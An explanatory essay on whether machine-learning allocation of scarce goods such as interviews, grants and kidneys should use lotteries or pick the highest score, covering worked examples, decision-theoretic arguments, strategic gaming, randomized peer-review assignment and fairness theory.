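# Lotteries or Highest Score: Randomization in AI Allocation Decisions

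## What is the choice between a lottery and picking the highest score?

An allocation decision determines who receives something scarce, such as a donor kidney, a job interview or a research grant. Institutions usually compare the candidates and choose the best, but sometimes they draw lots. Some public schools and medical schools have admitted students by lottery, and certain scarce treatments were allocated by lottery during the COVID-19 pandemic. Machine learning, meaning software that learns from past cases to predict new ones, makes comparison very easy. Once a model has scored every candidate, an institution only has to sort them by score and select from the top until the places run out.

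Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that many such systems should draw lots for at least some of the places. Jain and Wilson work on computing and statistics at MIT, and Creel is a philosopher at Northeastern University. Their proposal keeps the scores but changes the last step, where an institution turns them into decisions.

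### From application to decision

Suppose a company has many applicants and only a few interview slots. Software turns each application into features, which are measurable facts such as years of experience or type of degree. A model trained on earlier applicants converts these features into a score, often an estimated probability that the person will succeed by some definition. The company ranks the applicants by score and interviews everyone at or above a cutoff. If the cutoff is fixed, the number of people interviewed varies from month to month. If the number of slots is fixed at k, the cutoff is the k-th highest score and varies instead.

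A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do the scoring by reading a résumé and returning a number from 0 to 100. The same score can mean different things from different models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no shortlisting decisions. These cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73, so a 65 can mean an interview with one model and a rejection with another.

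*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) treats prediction and allocation as separate steps, and a lottery changes only the allocation. An allocation gives each person a selection probability, a number between 0 and 1 that is their chance of getting a place before the draw. The argmax rule, or top-k selection, gives the k places to the k highest scores, so every selection probability is 1 or 0 unless there is a tie at the cutoff. ("Argmax" is mathematical shorthand for the input at which a function is largest.) If two people share the cutoff score and only one place remains, the paper's version of the rule gives them a probability between 0 and 1, so even a strict ranking can end in a small lottery.

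### Five applicants and two places

Five people apply for two places, and a model estimates their chances of success at 0.90, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.30. Call them A to E, and assume for now that the estimates are accurate. Any selection rule then comes down to five selection probabilities that add up to two. To get the expected number of successes, multiply each person's selection probability *p* by that person's score *s* and add up the results:

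$$\text{expected successes} = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

| Applicant | Score | Argmax | Partial lottery | Weighted lottery | Uniform lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.72 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.68 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Expected successes** | | **1.62** | **1.60** | **1.43** | **1.32** |

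Argmax picks A and B, for a total score of 0.90 + 0.72 = 1.62. A uniform lottery gives everyone in the pool the same two-in-five chance, so its expected total is two-fifths of the pool's 3.30, or 1.32.

In a weighted lottery, applicants with higher scores or stronger claims have better odds. The version in the table uses a procedure from Jain and colleagues that draws one name with chances proportional to the scores, removes it, and draws again from the rest. The result, 1.43, is closer to the uniform lottery's than to argmax's. E still has a one-in-five chance, and A, easily the strongest applicant, has barely better than even odds.

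A partial lottery accepts the clearly strongest, rejects the clearly weakest and draws lots among the rest. Here A gets a place, E gets nothing, and B, C and D draw for the remaining place. Their average score is 0.70, so the expected total is 1.60 successes. This falls short of argmax by 0.02, a little over 1%, while the uniform lottery falls short by 0.30, nearly a fifth. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, call this shortfall regret. They list the New Zealand Health Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation among the funders that already award grants by partial lottery.

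The strength of the complaint that lotteries waste talent therefore depends on the type of lottery and how close the scores are. For a single place, the expected loss in score from a uniform draw is the best score in the draw minus the average. If C and D had scored 0.40, the expected loss from the same partial lottery would have been 0.21 instead of 0.02, but hardly anyone would have called the three applicants comparable. Deciding who counts as "clearly" strongest or weakest is a separate design problem.

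### Before and after the draw

People can judge a lottery ex ante (before the draw), by comparing chances, or ex post (after the draw), by comparing who won and who lost. Under argmax, which picks the highest score, the two views coincide because every chance is already 0 or 1.

In the partial lottery, B, C and D are equal ex ante, with a one-in-three chance each. Ex post, one of them has a place and the other two have nothing, as under argmax. Someone who cares only about final holdings will see no gain in equality, but someone who thinks a real chance is worth having will see a large one, since C and D went from no chance to one in three while B went from certainty to one in three. Much of the disagreement about fair lotteries is about how much weight to give the ex ante view. That view can't settle everything, because two heirs who toss a coin for an entire estate have equal chances even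 though one of them will get nothing.

The expected success of 1.60 is an ex ante average. Ex post, the two winners' scores add up to 1.62, 1.60 or 1.58, so the worst draw is only 0.04 below argmax. The uniform lottery is much riskier. It has a one in ten chance of picking D and E, whose scores total 0.98, and a three in ten chance of giving E a place and A none.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) excludes that last kind of result with a condition called ex post validity. If one candidate is clearly stronger than another on the evidence, the weaker one may win only if the stronger one also wins. The partial lottery in the example meets this condition as long as a gap of 0.04 doesn't count as clear evidence.

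### What the score stands for

We have not yet defined "success." A company might care about good work over many years, but it has no record of that for people it has not yet hired, so it has a model predict something that its files do contain. That substitute is called a proxy objective, the measurable quantity a system optimizes in place of what its users care about. In one example from Jain and colleagues, a company allocates interviews by each candidate's likelihood of being hired. Under that definition, the 1.62 expected successes are 1.62 job offers. If the company's managers have hired badly in the past, an accurate model will reproduce their mistakes in its predictions.

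Hospitals also triage patients with algorithms that predict survival or life expectancy after treatment. Using Swiss unemployment data, Jain and colleagues measure a person's claim to job-search help by whether they would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. This is a sensible measure of need, but such a person might stay unemployed for a year even with the help.

Goldberg and colleagues cite evidence that grant review scores poorly predict later citations. They add that review scales are arbitrary, so a one-point difference may not be worth the same at the top of the scale as in the middle. Scores can also change considerably depending on the outcome a model is trained to predict. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), replacing proxy labels or outdated data with a much larger set of labeled post-release outcomes improved the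 predictions, narrowed differences in error rates and brought the risk scores closer to expert judgment.

A score can therefore mislead because the estimate is inaccurate (C's true chance might be 0.75, for example) or because it accurately estimates the wrong quantity. More data of the same kind can improve the estimate but can't fix a badly chosen target. An argument for lotteries based on one of these problems may not apply to the other.

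### Chance by design and chance by accident

Selection already involves plenty of chance, which raises the question of why anyone should add more. Human judges disagree with each other about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions on similar ones. Models also depend on chance, because training usually starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in the process. A different seed can produce a model that is about as accurate overall but makes different predictions about particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity.

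*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) shows that in medical diagnosis, some patients' results depended on the random seed used to train the model. Independently trained models are expected to disagree roughly as often as each is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about one patient in ten will disagree about roughly one in ten. Among the five applicants, retraining would most easily reorder B, C and D.

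*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) likens this to a coin that the developer flips while designing the model. A seed makes a bad lottery because the developer flips that coin only once. If it lands against D, D loses every time anyone runs that model on the same application.

Language models add a different kind of chance because they write by drawing each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model should always produce the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why answers vary even then. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, so an applicant's result can depend on how busy the server was. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), computational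 noise of this general kind significantly affects token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect near 0 or 1, so close decisions are the most exposed to it.

Raising the temperature doesn't turn the model into a fair coin, either. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a coin toss 50 times each, at temperature 1 and with reasoning off. OpenAI's GPT 5.1 split 84% to 16% in English and 54% to 46% in Chinese, though nobody had chosen those odds.

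Some apparent noise in a model's decisions is systematic. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, held candidates' qualifications fixed and varied only the presentation of their résumés, such as wording, structure and polish. Two of the models they tested reversed 29.6% and 41.4% of their pairwise decisions. An applicant whose formatting suits the model badly may keep losing for that reason. Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that a lottery is fair because equal chances reflect equal claims, which is a reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased.

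Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a designed lottery on similar grounds. They grant that inconsistent people should produce more varied decisions than an algorithm, but nothing ties that variation to people's claims. Claims, a term they take from the philosopher John Broome, are fairness-based reasons why a person should have a good. Social bias can also concentrate the bad results on members of marginalized groups. They further argue that fairness requires a form of randomness that fits the problem and the data. A designer can choose how many places are allocated by lottery and whose odds should be better, but can't control the effects of a recruiter's mood in the same way.

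The argument about fit is more convincing than the one about bias. A weighted lottery that takes its weights from a biased score has biased odds, even if it was deliberately designed. But whoever designs a lottery has to write down the odds, and other people can then object to them.

### Which decisions the question covers

The choice between picking the highest score (argmax) and holding a lottery arises when a good is scarce and indivisible and several people have competing claims to it. If there is enough for everyone, nobody needs to choose. If the good can be divided, the claimants can share it. A funder can sometimes split its budget into smaller grants, but a surgeon can't divide a kidney among patients.

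The choice between a lottery and the highest score does not apply to criminal verdicts, even though courts use risk scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry calls justice comparative when what one person is due depends on what others can claim, as with slices of a pie, and non-comparative when it depends only on facts about that person. Verdicts are non-comparative because guilt depends on what the defendant did, and acquitting one person does not leave fewer acquittals for others. A coin toss can fairly decide which team kicks off because neither team has a prior claim to do so, but a trial exists to find a correct answer that is already there before it starts. Jain and colleagues conclude that randomizing criminal outcomes would be unfair.

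The case for a lottery depends on the structure of the decision, whichever institution makes it. If a court had ten places in a treatment program and thirty eligible defendants, giving a place to one would mean denying it to another, and there could again be a case for a lottery. Removing a limit on places can have the opposite effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an academic honor that several candidates deserve about equally, under rules that allow fewer honors than there are candidates. The cap makes them compete for places, whereas without it each could be judged on their own record.

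## If the objective is right, can a lottery beat picking the best?

In the five-applicant example, every lottery produced fewer expected successes than argmax. Whatever the scores, as long as they are accurate and the company cares only about the total number of successes, no lottery over a fixed set of options can do better on average than the best option in the set.

### A lottery's value is an average

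Let $V_j$ be the value of option $j$ and $q_j$ the probability that the lottery picks it. No option is worth more than the best one, $V_{\max}$, and the probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\sum_j q_j V_j \;\le\; \sum_j q_j V_{\max} \;=\; V_{\max}$$

A lottery has the same expected score as picking the best option if it draws only from options exactly tied for best, and a lower expected score otherwise.

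With two places to fill, each option is a pair of applicants. Argmax always picks the best pair, A and B. The partial lottery's 1.60 is the average over the three pairs it can pick, and the uniform lottery's 1.32 is the average over all ten possible pairs.

The argument holds even if the value of a pair isn't the sum of two scores. If C and D worked so well together that the company valued the pair at 1.70, they would be the best option, and picking them for certain would beat any lottery. Argmax on individual scores would miss them, which is a reason to score pairs rather than to randomize.

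The argument holds only if each option has the same value however the company chooses it. If applicants behave differently because they know there will be a draw, the values change. $V$ must also include everything the company cares about. A tally of this month's successes leaves out what the company learns for next month and any value that a fair chance has for the people who get one.

### Uncertain scores don't change the result

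Picking the candidate with the higher expected chance of success can beat a lottery even when, as defenders of lotteries often argue, scores are too noisy to separate candidates like B and C. Suppose the company knows that B's chance of success is 0.72, while C's is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.95. C has an even chance of being the better candidate, but the expected chance of success is 0.72 if the company picks B, 0.70 if it picks C and 0.71 if it tosses a coin.

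A funder that cares only about exceptional projects might instead count only candidates whose true chance is above 0.9. C then has a one-in-two chance of qualifying and B has none, so the funder should pick C and again has no reason to flip a coin.

Goldberg and colleagues prove a general version of this in Proposition 2.1. A funder sees review data $y$ about proposals whose true quality is $\theta$, and it knows the joint probability distribution of the two. It chooses a ranking $\pi$ and receives a utility $u(\pi, \theta)$, which can be any function. The funder may use a randomized rule, which turns each set of reviews into a probability distribution over rankings, but some deterministic rule always does at least as well in expected utility.

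The proof fixes one set of reviews at a time. Given $y$, every ranking has an expected utility, and since there are finitely many rankings, at least one has the highest. The deterministic rule picks it:

$$f(y) \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[u(\pi,\theta) \mid y\right]$$

For a given set of reviews $y$, a randomized rule can only average over rankings, so it can't do better than the best single ranking. Choosing the best ranking for every possible set of reviews gives a complete rule with no randomness.

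The Swiss National Science Foundation is one of the funders that already use partial lotteries. Its statistical model treats each reviewer's score as the proposal's true quality plus errors particular to that reviewer. The foundation uses the model to compute a range of plausible qualities for each proposal, then draws lots among those whose range includes the funding line. It argues that randomizing accounts for the uncertainty and so leads to better decisions, but the model has already accounted for the uncertainty. If the foundation trusts its model, the draw may lower the expected quality of the proposals it funds.

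A funder who doubts the model could still defend the lottery. Goldberg and colleagues point out that models of reviewer error have performed poorly in practice, and that funders usually have no record of true quality to check them against. Their case for randomizing therefore leaves out the model's probabilities and compares selection rules by their worst case instead of their expected utility.

### The dispute over noise

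The averaging argument seems to clash with engineering practice. *Why Be Random?*, a philosophy paper, observes that engineers routinely add random noise to deterministic algorithms and often get better results. It gives the example of AlphaZero, a champion Go program that randomizes the actions it explores.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued that people should distrust any proof that randomizing improves an algorithm. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), he worked through a case where such a proof looks sound. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from $n$ experts, who all start with a weight of 1. It predicts the answer with more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes $m$ mistakes, the algorithm makes at most $2.41(m + \log_2 n)$ mistakes.

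The randomized version predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of weight on "yes." Its expected number of mistakes is at most $1.39m + 2\ln n$. With 16 experts ($n$), the best of whom makes 10 mistakes ($m$), the limit falls from about 34 mistakes to about 19.

Both numbers are upper limits for the worst possible sequence of cases. To get near 34, an opponent would have to know the weights and choose cases in which slightly more than half the weight is wrong each time the algorithm errs. The proof for the randomized version allows the opponent to know the weights but not the coin flips. Yudkowsky points out that an opponent who knew the flips in advance could force the algorithm past the improved limit.

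Yudkowsky expected the deterministic version to do better on ordinary data. Suppose "yes" is right 75% of the time when it has three-quarters of the weight. Always answering "yes" in those cases gives 75% accuracy, while answering "yes" at random three times in four gives only 62.5% ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). A commenter who simulated both versions with independent experts also found the randomized one did worse on average.

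Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in the comments with a search problem. A string of $n$ bits contains exactly $n/4$ ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which half. If the string has 1,000 bits, someone who knows the search order can arrange them so that the first 250 checks find only zeros. If positions are checked at random, each check has a 1/4 chance of finding a one, so it takes about four checks on average, however the string is arranged.

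Aaronson accepted the averaging argument that, once the probability distribution over strings is fixed, some deterministic search does at least as well as a random one. For example, if the ones fall at random within their half, a search that alternates between the halves needs about as few looks as a random search. But he objected that programmers seldom know the distribution. They want a program to work on whatever input it gets, including input from users they will never meet.

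Yudkowsky and Aaronson agreed on the mathematics, but Yudkowsky dropped the assumption of a hostile environment that can foresee everything except a coin flip, while Aaronson dropped the assumption of a known distribution. Yudkowsky still accepted randomizing against real opponents. Playing at random is the best defense against a rock-paper-scissors player who can predict any pattern, although it wins no more than a third of the time.

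Randomizing can also be practical, because working out the best deterministic method can take a lot of thought or computing time, and a random one may be good enough. That seems a weak reason for a lottery among job applicants, because once a model has scored them, sorting the list takes almost no effort. An institution that understands its pool of applicants is in the situation Yudkowsky had in mind, unless the applicants know the rule and can adapt to it.

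### When applicants adapt

Suppose a company treats a certificate as proof of skill, and two certificates, X and Y, are equally informative. An unqualified applicant can fake either one at a cost $c$, measured as a fraction of the job's value to them. If the company always checks X, faking X is worthwhile whenever $c$ is below 1.

Now the company announces that it will toss a coin for each applicant to decide which certificate to check. One fake works only half the time, and two fakes cost $2c$. At $c = 0.6$, a single fake costs 0.6 for an expected gain of 0.5, and a pair costs 1.2 for a gain of 1, so the applicant fakes neither. At $c = 0.3$, faking both is worthwhile, so the coin toss doesn't deter the applicant. When $c$ is above 1, nobody would fake a certificate even without the coin toss. The coin toss therefore helps only when $c$ is between 0.5 and 1.

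This doesn't contradict the averaging argument, because always checking X and always checking Y both work less well when applicants can predict the check. Flipping a coin changes what applicants do before the company makes its decision.

The company could instead require both certificates, another deterministic rule that deters the same applicant. But this rule also rejects qualified people who hold only one, whereas the coin gives them an even chance. Whether randomizing is better can therefore depend on which deterministic rules the company is able or willing to use.

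Researchers call the general problem strategic classification. An institution publishes a classifier, a rule that sorts people into accepted and rejected. People then spend money or effort changing their features to get accepted. The institution wants the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has adapted. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies an institution that publishes a probability distribution over classifiers and draws a new classifier from it for each person. The best distribution can't be worse than the best single classifier, since the institution could put all the probability on that one.

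Their toy example places people along a line, with a cluster of unqualified people in the middle and a cluster of qualified people on each side. Half of the people are qualified. A single cutoff between two clusters has an error rate of 0.61, because it lets every unqualified person move across it and rejects many of the qualified people on the far side. An even mixture of the two best cutoffs, which face in opposite directions, has an error rate of 0.5, because unqualified people have to choose which one to cross.

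This is a weak case for a lottery, because rejecting everybody would also be wrong exactly half the time, as would tossing a coin without looking at anyone's features. Geary and Gouk have a better example, in which a ball of qualified people sits inside a ring of unqualified ones. Each available classifier is a parabola that can point in any direction, and each has an error rate of 0.43 after people adapt. Choosing randomly between two parabolas lowers the error rate to 0.34, because some unqualified people could manage to cross either boundary but not both, and half a chance of being accepted isn't worth the effort to them.

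The condition for a mixture to win is simple to state. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ after people adapt to it, $R^*$ the lowest such rate for any single classifier in the allowed family, and $R(Q)$ the error rate of an even mixture of $f$ and $f'$. Geary and Gouk define

$$\Lambda = R(f) + R(f') - 2R(Q)$$

If people could find out which classifier they were going to face, $R(Q)$ would just be the average of $R(f)$ and $R(f')$, and $\Lambda$ would be zero. A positive $\Lambda$ measures how much the uncertainty improves on that average. The mixture beats the best single classifier exactly when

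$$\Lambda > \left[R(f) - R^*\right] + \left[R(f') - R^*\right]$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy the institution gives up by using two classifiers that may each be worse than the best one. A good pair is therefore accurate before anyone games it, and it is hard to game both classifiers in the same way.

Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on datasets about house prices, consumer credit and card fraud. At the most favorable level of gaming difficulty for each dataset, the mixture raised accuracy over the best single tree by 0.15, 0.08 and 0.13, respectively. These best-case gains come from one split of the data. The advantage disappeared when gaming was very easy or very hard, as in the certificate example, and using more than two trees brought little further benefit.

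They also compared randomizing with keeping a fixed classifier secret. At first, the secret classifier did as well as the mixture, and much better on two of the datasets. But once simulated applicants on the card-fraud data had pooled about 100 decisions, they could work out which tree the institution was using, and its accuracy fell below the mixture's. Even applicants who know everything about a randomized rule can't predict their own draw. This works only if the institution really makes the draws it has announced.

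### Colluding reviewers

Large computer science conferences have a similar problem when they assign papers to reviewers. Software scores the similarity of each reviewer-paper pair, based partly on the reviewer's past work and partly on their "bids" for the papers they want. It then picks the assignment with the highest total similarity. A reviewer who has promised a friend a good review can bid for the friend's paper and, if the rule is predictable, be fairly confident of getting it. Other reviewers bid for papers they want rejected.

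Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, cap the probability that any reviewer is assigned to any paper. Their algorithm first finds the assignment probabilities with the highest expected total similarity under that cap. It then draws an assignment that matches those probabilities and gives every paper its full number of reviewers. With a cap of 50%, a reviewer who lies about their interests or expertise still has at most a 50% chance of getting a particular paper.

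On data reconstructed from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference, the 50% ceiling kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity score. A loss like the missing 9.2% is expected from the averaging argument. The benefit is fewer corrupt reviews, which the similarity score doesn't measure. Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) report in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* that several AAAI conferences on artificial intelligence have used the method, and that the conference-management site OpenReview offers it.

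Randomizing may also make it harder for colluders to trust each other. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models strangers who meet online and agree to bid on each other's papers. In their simulation, randomized assignment cut the success rate of the strongest collusion strategy from 0.673 to 0.311, while honest reviewers' matches kept 96.8% of their quality.

Bids are private, so a colluder whose partner never gets the paper can't tell whether the partner had bad luck or never bid. At a success rate of 0.673, a loyal partner would miss three times in a row only 3.5% of the time, so three misses would look like cheating. At a rate of 0.311, this would happen 33% of the time. Xing and Brian conclude that under randomization, no rule for dropping partners both deters cheating and spares the unlucky. They advise conferences to publish the ceiling because its effect depends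 partly on what colluders believe about their chances. These results come from a simulation in which colluders calculate their interests carefully, since no conference releases the bidding data needed for a direct test.

### Learning about the people who were not picked

A company that always hires the highest-scoring applicants learns how they perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome a model learns from. This makes a model that underrates a group of applicants much harder to correct than one that overrates it, because the company hires overrated applicants and sees them fail, but never hires the underrated ones and so gets no evidence of the error.

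One remedy is to sometimes pick people whose prospects are uncertain, to learn about them. Thompson sampling is a well-known way to do this. The company keeps a probability distribution for each group's success rate, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the group with the highest draw. It then updates that group's distribution when the result comes in.

Suppose 72 of 100 past hires from one training program succeeded, and 2 of 3 from a new program. If the company starts out treating all success rates as equally likely, its estimates are now about 0.72 and 0.60. Argmax would choose the older program every time. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible success rate for each program and chooses the program with the higher draw. Because the new program's estimate is so uncertain, its draw is higher about 32% of the time. The new program therefore gets about a third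 of the next places, and fewer later on if its graduates do badly.

However, exploration doesn't require randomness. The company could add an uncertainty bonus to each estimate and pick the highest total. With a bonus of one standard deviation, the older program gets about 0.76 and the new one 0.80, so this deterministic rule chooses the new program. The averaging argument explains why such a rule should exist. If the company has a model it trusts and counts the value of what it will learn, some single plan for whom to hire after each possible history is at least as good as any lottery over plans.

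A random draw is more useful for comparing people fairly. A company with 50 places and 100 applicants, 50 with high scores and 50 with low ones, could draw 40 people by lot from the high scorers and 10 from the low scorers.

| Group | Applicants | Selection probability | Selected | Successes | Successes ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Low scores | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 30 |
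| **Total** | **100** | | **50** | **38** | **70** |

Of the 50 people selected, 38 (76%) succeeded. That overstates the success rate of the whole pool, because high scorers were four times as likely to be selected. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each success by the person's selection probability. Each selected low scorer had a one-in-five chance of selection, so they count as five people. The weighted total is 70 successes among 100 applicants, an estimated success rate of 70%.

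Argmax would have taken all 50 high scorers. At the same 80% success rate, it would have expected 40 successes, about two more than the lottery produced. But the lottery gave the company evidence about low scorers. If its model had given them a 30% chance of success and been right, six or more of the ten would have succeeded only about 5% of the time. Ten people is a small sample, though, and each carries a large weight, so one more success among them would have raised the estimate for the whole pool by five percentage points.

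A manager could have filled the same ten places by choosing the most promising low scorers. The company would still have explored, but if six of the ten succeeded, it wouldn't know whether the model was wrong about low scorers or the manager was good at spotting exceptions. With a draw, the selected ten differ from the other forty only by chance, even in ways nobody recorded.

The weighting fails for anyone whose selection probability is zero, since they have no outcomes to weight. Xu and colleagues discuss the requirement that this probability be above zero, known as positivity, for conference reviewing. After a randomized assignment, organizers can use the reviews they received to estimate how good the reviews would have been under a different way of scoring similarity, but only if every pairing the alternative would make had some chance of occurring in the draw. A lottery that spreads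 its probability widely lets organizers test more alternatives.

When scores are close, a lottery sacrifices few expected successes, but it also takes longer to produce useful evidence. The partial lottery among B, C and D lowers expected successes by 0.02 per round. To distinguish a true success rate of 0.72 from one of 0.68 at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a company would need about 2,000 people in each group. If the people scored at 0.68 actually had a success rate of 0.85, about 150 in each group would be enough. Lotteries near the cutoff are therefore better for detecting large errors in a model than for determining which of two similar candidates is stronger.

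### Lotteries as experiments

A lottery can also show whether the thing being allocated helps the people who receive it. If a funder gives grants to the highest-scoring scientists, they may do better than the others because they were stronger to begin with. If the funder assigns grants by lottery, winners and losers start out alike on average, so later differences between them are evidence about the grant's effect.

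The best-known example began as a way to ration public health insurance. In 2008, Oregon's Medicaid program had room for about 10,000 more low-income adults, and about 90,000 people signed up. The state drew names by lot. A team of economists led by Amy Finkelstein and Katherine Baicker then followed both the people whose names were drawn and those whose names weren't.

Winning gave people only the right to apply for insurance, and many winners never enrolled. The researchers compared all the winners with all the losers, whether or not they ended up insured, because people who complete an application may differ from people who don't. They also adjusted for household size. Everyone in a winner's household could apply, so people in larger households had better odds, by an amount the researchers could calculate.

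Insurance increased people's use of health care and reduced medical debt and depression. After about two years, the researchers found no clear improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. Giving the places to the sickest applicants might have directed the insurance to people who needed it more. But the insured group would then have been sicker from the start, so a simple comparison with the uninsured group would have been misleading.

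An institution can sometimes run an experiment without allocating any places by lot. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each of 19,545 applications. The researchers had trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data, and the models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, a virtual coin toss decided which model's score the officers saw.

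The officers still made every admission decision. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little influence on the officers.

That conclusion needs some caution because the university admitted so few of these applicants, only about 4% when officers saw the lower score. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of showing the higher score runs from roughly −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, so the data can't rule out that it raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The design also can't show how rejected applicants would have done at the university, since the coin flip decided only which score officers saw, not who was admitted.

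## Why draw lots between people with equal claims?

When two candidates tie, tossing a coin between them gives the same expected score as picking either one outright, so the averaging argument gives no reason for or against the toss. Many people think there is a reason to prefer it. Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Tossing a coin seems better than just giving the kidney to Ann.

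Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case like this against the leading theory of social choice. A planner is indifferent about which of two people gets the good, but strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either of them, because the toss gives both what Diamond called a "fair shake."

### Why expected utility is indifferent

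The theory came from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. It makes social welfare a weighted sum of individual utilities, which are numbers measuring how good an outcome is for each person. The planner chooses whatever has the highest expected social welfare. Let $W(A)$ be social welfare if Ann gets the kidney and $W(B)$ if Bob does. Neither outcome is better, so $W(A) = W(B)$, and

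$$W(\text{coin}) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(B) = W(A)$$

The planner must therefore be indifferent between the coin toss and giving the kidney to Ann. Subtracting a penalty for inequality wouldn't change this, because only one patient gets a kidney in either case and the penalty is the same. A program that scores every possible final allocation and maximizes the expected score will rate the coin toss no higher than giving Ann the kidney, however much its designers care about equality.

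Diamond's planner violates the independence axiom, which holds that two equally good options remain equally good when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. If "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" are equally good, and each is mixed half-and-half with "Ann gets it," the first still gives it to Ann for certain and the second becomes a coin toss between Ann and Bob. Under the axiom, these results are equally good, but the planner strictly prefers the toss.

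An alternative, the ex ante approach, is to calculate each person's expected utility before comparing people. This approach favors the coin toss, but it has its own weakness. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) compares three options, with a utility of 1 for getting the good and 0 for going without. In one, labeled "shared fate," the coin decides whether both people get the good or neither does.

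| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower of the two people's chances | Expected utility of whoever ends up worse off | Average of the two measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann outright | Ann | Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Ann | Bob | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shared fate | Both | Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin toss ties with the shared fate if we compare only people's chances, and with giving the good to Ann if we compare only final results. Fleurbaey thinks the intuitive ranking puts the shared fate first, the coin toss second and giving the good to Ann last. Ben Porath and colleagues proposed combining a measure of chances (ex ante) with a measure of final results (ex post). Weighting the two equally, as in the last column, produces the intuitive ranking.

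### The planner who keeps tossing

Suppose the coin lands heads. The planner can now give the kidney to Ann or toss again, which looks exactly like the choice before the first toss. A planner who preferred to toss then should prefer to toss now, and again after every later toss, so nobody ever gets the kidney.

The economist Peter Hammond raised this objection in defense of expected utility. He relied on the requirements that people be dynamically consistent, meaning that they still want to carry out their plans when the time comes, and that their decisions depend only on what can still happen.

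One reply is that a planner should take past tosses into account. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discusses a parent with one treat and two children. If the child who loses the toss asks for another toss, the parent can answer, "You had your chance." Ignoring the past after a toss means ignoring what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports that Machina saw ignoring the past as the independence assumption applied over time. A planner who has already rejected that assumption has no reason to accept it in this form. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal later developed a theory in which the need for a toss depends on whether one has already taken place.

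Other replies challenge the argument's idea of rationality. Hill (2020) argues that economists have formalized dynamic consistency incorrectly and that a better version removes the conflict. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if people value a prospect for itself, not just for what it may lead to, their strange behavior over a series of choices doesn't prove them irrational. But even if repeated tossing isn't irrational, Ann and Bob may still be waiting for a kidney, and taking past tosses into account would at least end the tossing.

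A program that follows the parent's policy needs a record of the draw. Without one, running the program again would redo the allocation, and an official could keep rerunning it until a favorite won.

Another reply is to keep the independence axiom and redescribe the outcomes. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney because the planner chose her." If a kidney is worth 1 to either patient and a fair procedure adds 0.1, the coin toss is worth 1.1 whichever way it lands, while giving the kidney to Ann without a toss is worth 1. A second toss adds nothing, because the patients have already had a fair procedure. Broome defends a version of this reply.

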